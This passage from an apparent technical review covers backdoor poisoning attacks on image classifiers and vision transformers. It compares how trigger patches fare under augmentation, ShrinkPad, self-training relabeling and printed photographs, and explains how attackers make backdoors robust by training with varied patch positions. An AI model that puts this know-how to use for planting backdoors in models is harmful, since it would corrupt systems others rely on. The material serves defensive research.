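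In *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) measured a similar but much smaller effect. They retrained a ResNet-18 on Imagenette after poisoning 5% of the training images. Random rotations, crops and flips lowered the success rate of a 50×50 corner patch from 15.0% to 10.5%, but raised the success rate of random noise over the whole image from 41.3% to 63.3%.

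The result for the patch is weak evidence because the attack barely worked to begin with. With ten classes, even a model with no backdoor could score about 10% by chance. Luo and colleagues also trained for only one pass, so each poisoned image appeared in only one random version, which gave the model little chance to learn the patch in many places.

Augmentation doesn't always stop a fixed patch. In *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a VGG-16 on part of CIFAR-10 with 4-pixel crops, left-right flips and small rotations. A 5×5 patch in the bottom right corner succeeded 100% of the time in a dirty-label attack with a 10% poison rate. A clean-label attack that poisoned half of the target class succeeded 99.6% of the time. The larger patch and the large amount of poison probably made up for the copies of the patch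 that the crops damaged.

Other augmentations cover the patch instead of moving it. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) tested CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image onto another and mixes their labels. CutMix lowered the success rate of a 4×4 patch from 100% to 36%. Mixup, which blends two whole images, did not stop the attack.

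*Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) tested augmentation as a way to erase a backdoor. Blanking out a random 3×3 square in each image lowered a standard patch attack's success rate from 100% to 28%, while mixup lowered it to 68%. The paper concludes that augmentation weakens a backdoor only if the altered images resemble the trigger.

### Patterns that look the same after a flip

A backdoor survives a flip that leaves its trigger unchanged. In the four-corner pattern, the copies on the right are mirror images of the copies on the left, so a left-right flip swaps them and the pattern stays the same. The flip moves a plain white square in one corner to the other side of the image, even though the square itself is symmetrical.

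The clean-label attack that Li and colleagues tested put a symmetrical trigger with an opacity of 0.25 on a quarter of the target class's images.

| Network | No change | Flip | ShrinkPad, 2 pixels | ShrinkPad, 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 95.6% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 3.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 98.7% | 98.8% | 24.2% | 4.8% |

Flipping had no real effect on the success rate because the trigger is symmetric, but shrinking the images by 4 pixels nearly eliminated it.

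If this trigger was the four-corner pattern, ShrinkPad should sometimes return one of the four patches to its original corner. This happens in 4 of 9 positions (44%) when it shrinks the image by 2 pixels, and in 4 of 25 (16%) when it shrinks it by 4. The measured rates with 4 pixels are well below 16%, so a single returned patch was usually not enough to activate the backdoor. Shrinking also blurs the patch, which may have contributed.

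### Training with the patch in many positions

An attacker who controls training can prepare the model for these defenses. Li and colleagues applied a random flip and a random ShrinkPad of up to 4 pixels to the poisoned images during training. In simplified form, the model minimizes

average over random changes T of loss(f(T(x')), target class)

together with its usual loss on clean images. Here x' is a patched image and f is the model. Averaging over every possible change would take too long, so they drew one random change for each image. The table gives the attack success rates of the resulting models.

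| Trigger | Network | No change | Flip | ShrinkPad, 2 pixels | ShrinkPad, 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque patch | VGG-19 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Opaque patch | ResNet-34 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint patch | VGG-19 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Faint patch | ResNet-34 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Clean-label trigger | VGG-19 | 86.0% | 86.3% | 97.2% | 90.9% |
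| Clean-label trigger | ResNet-34 | 96.4% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 98.7% |

When the opaque patch had always been in one corner during training, the same defenses cut its success rate to between 1% and 23%. The network designs, patch and dataset were the same, so this is strong evidence that the fixed training position caused the backdoor's earlier failures.

ShrinkPad adds a black border, which could itself become a trigger if only the poisoned images had one. Li and colleagues ruled this out by transforming the clean training images in the same way for these tests.

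That precaution makes the experiment relevant to attackers who only supply data. A victim who flips and shrinks every training image, including the attacker's stamped ones, would train the model in the same way. Random crops should have a similar effect, but unlike ShrinkPad, they sometimes cut off the patch.

The varied training made the clean-label attack less effective on unchanged test images. On VGG-19, its success rate fell from 95.6% to 86.0%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of poisoned images, 1,250 compared with 12,500 for the opaque patch. Experiments with random placement also suggest that a patch that varies more takes more examples to learn. The attack did better on shrunk images than on unchanged ones, perhaps because the model had seen mostly shrunk images in training.

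The backdoor is protected only against movement within the range used in training. When Li and colleagues shrank test images by more than 4 pixels, the attack's success rate fell sharply. They also varied the maximum shrinkage in training and tested each model with a 4-pixel ShrinkPad. As the training maximum approached 4, the success rate rose from about 0% to almost 100%. A defender could therefore try larger shifts than the attacker trained for, but these are likely to reduce accuracy on clean images.

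### Moving the patch before relabeling

Another test of movement outside the training range comes from self-training, in which a teacher model labels images and a student model learns from those labels. Pal and colleagues used 10,000 labeled and 40,000 unlabeled CIFAR-10 images. In their dirty-label experiments, 10% of the labeled images carried the patch and the target label.

Ordinary self-training preserved the backdoor because the teacher also assigned patched images to the target class. Pal and colleagues therefore looked for an image transformation that would disable the teacher's backdoor. No single one worked against every attack, but enlarging a random crop of half the image and flipping it upside down considerably reduced the attack's success. The teacher had trained with small crops and left-right flips, but never with upside-down images.

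This combination also reduced accuracy on clean images to about 20%, so it would be useless as a defense at test time. Pal and colleagues instead applied it only when the teacher relabeled the 10,000 labeled images. The student then trained on the original images with the new labels.

| Patch or attack | Patched share of unlabeled images | Success, ordinary self-training | Success, transformed before relabeling | Clean accuracy |
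|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray patch | 10% | 100% | 75.0% | 75.3% → 70.5% |
| Color patch | 10% | 100% | 50.9% | 76.5% → 70.4% |
| Gray patch | 1% | 100% | 2.4% | 80.9% → 73.4% |
| Color patch | 1% | 100% | 5.0% | 80.5% → 71.5% |
| Clean-label attack | 25% of target class | 98.6% | 44.9% | 81.4% → 73.4% |

The method worked well only when few of the unlabeled images had the patch. This is probably because the teacher labeled the unlabeled images without transforming them, so it still assigned most of the patched ones to the target class. When 10% of the unlabeled images were patched, there were about 4,000 of them, compared with 1,000 patched images in the relabeled set. At 1%, there were only about 400, so the relabeled images, many of which no longer had the target label, could outweigh them.

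### Photographs of printed patches

Li and colleagues also used their photographs of printed CIFAR-10 images, on which the fixed patch had failed, to test the model trained with random flips and shrinking. The model classified every photograph shown in the paper as "deer", the target class, probably because its training images had included the patch at different positions and sizes. The result was the same for photographs of patched pictures that didn't resemble the CIFAR-10 training images.

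Li and colleagues show only a few photographs and don't report how this model classified similar ones without the patch, so some of the "deer" predictions could be ordinary mistakes. But the model trained with a fixed patch gave correct answers, which shows that the pictures were still recognizable after printing.

The traffic sign experiment by Gu and colleagues fits the same explanation. They trained a backdoor with patches of varying size and position, and a real Post-it note triggered it in the one photograph they tested.

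*BadCLIP++* (2026) also found that fixed patches are sensitive to the camera's position. It used printed stickers to test several attacks on models that learn from images and text together. The plain patch attack became much less effective when the camera was at an angle or the object was off center. This comparison is based on example images, and the stickers had printing errors such as uneven color and blurred edges, so it doesn't separate the effect of position from that of appearance.

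### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square tiles, converts each tile into a list of numbers, and adds to it a second list that encodes the tile's position. Attention then combines information from all the tiles, giving some more influence than others. The network applies the same weights to every tile, so a patch that exactly fills one tile produces the same numbers if it is moved to fill another, apart from the position code. This could make a transformer less sensitive to the patch's location.

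In *PASTA*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained both types of network with a patch in a fixed position, then moved it at test time. They moved it one pixel at a time for the convolutional networks and one tile (16 pixels) at a time for the transformer. The patch either replaced the pixels under it or added a faint pattern to them. The table gives the success rate averaged over the tested positions.

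| Network | Dataset | Patch, in pixels | Position in training | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 3×3, faint or replacing | top left or center | about 10% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | ImageNet | 3×3, replacing | top left | 5.0% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | ImageNet | 9×9, replacing | top left | 7.5% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained | ImageNet | 16×16, faint | center | 79.8% |
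| Vision transformer, pretrained | ImageNet | 16×16, replacing | center | 99.3% |

In the small convolutional network, the attack worked well only when the patch was exactly where it had been in training. That position is 1 of 900, so it adds only about 0.1 points to the average. The remaining 10% or so may be images already in the target class.

The small convolutional network and the transformer also differed in dataset, image size, patch size and pretraining. ResNet-18, like the transformer, was pretrained and used ImageNet, so its low averages make dataset and pretraining less likely explanations for the transformer's result. However, both of its patches were smaller than the transformer's, and Liu and colleagues trained it only with the patch in the top left.

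Training position also had a large effect in the transformer. The faint patch, when trained in the top left tile, worked well only in that tile's row and column. Patches trained in the center worked much less well in the four corner tiles. This is possibly because position codes are often similar within a row or column, so a tile in the same row may give the network an input closer to the ones it was trained on.

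Fainter patches worked in fewer places. Liu and colleagues measured a patch's strength as the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. When the patch was in the center during training, raising its strength from 0.5 to 4 increased the average success rate from 67.0% to 98.9%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these strengths are typical pixel changes of about 5 and 37 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

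Varying the training position also helped here, but only for some positions. Alternating the faint patch between two tiles away from the corners gave an average success rate about 10% higher than using the central tile alone, but alternating it between two opposite corners gave an average of only 68.8%.

A backdoor in a vision transformer doesn't always survive when the patch moves. In a later comparison in the same paper, a plain patch the size of one tile succeeded 99.9% of the time on ImageNet in its original position, but averaged 1.2% across all tiles. The difference might be because the patch was in a corner during training, where attackers usually put this kind of patch.

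The transformer tests also provide little evidence about shifts of a few pixels, because Liu and colleagues moved the patch by whole tiles, so it always filled one tile exactly. If the patch moved two pixels to the right, 14 of its columns would stay in the old tile and two would enter the next, and neither tile would contain the pattern from training. Most crops and ShrinkPad shifts split the patch this way. Moving the patch across the transformer's images one pixel at a time would allow a fairer comparison with the convolutional networks.
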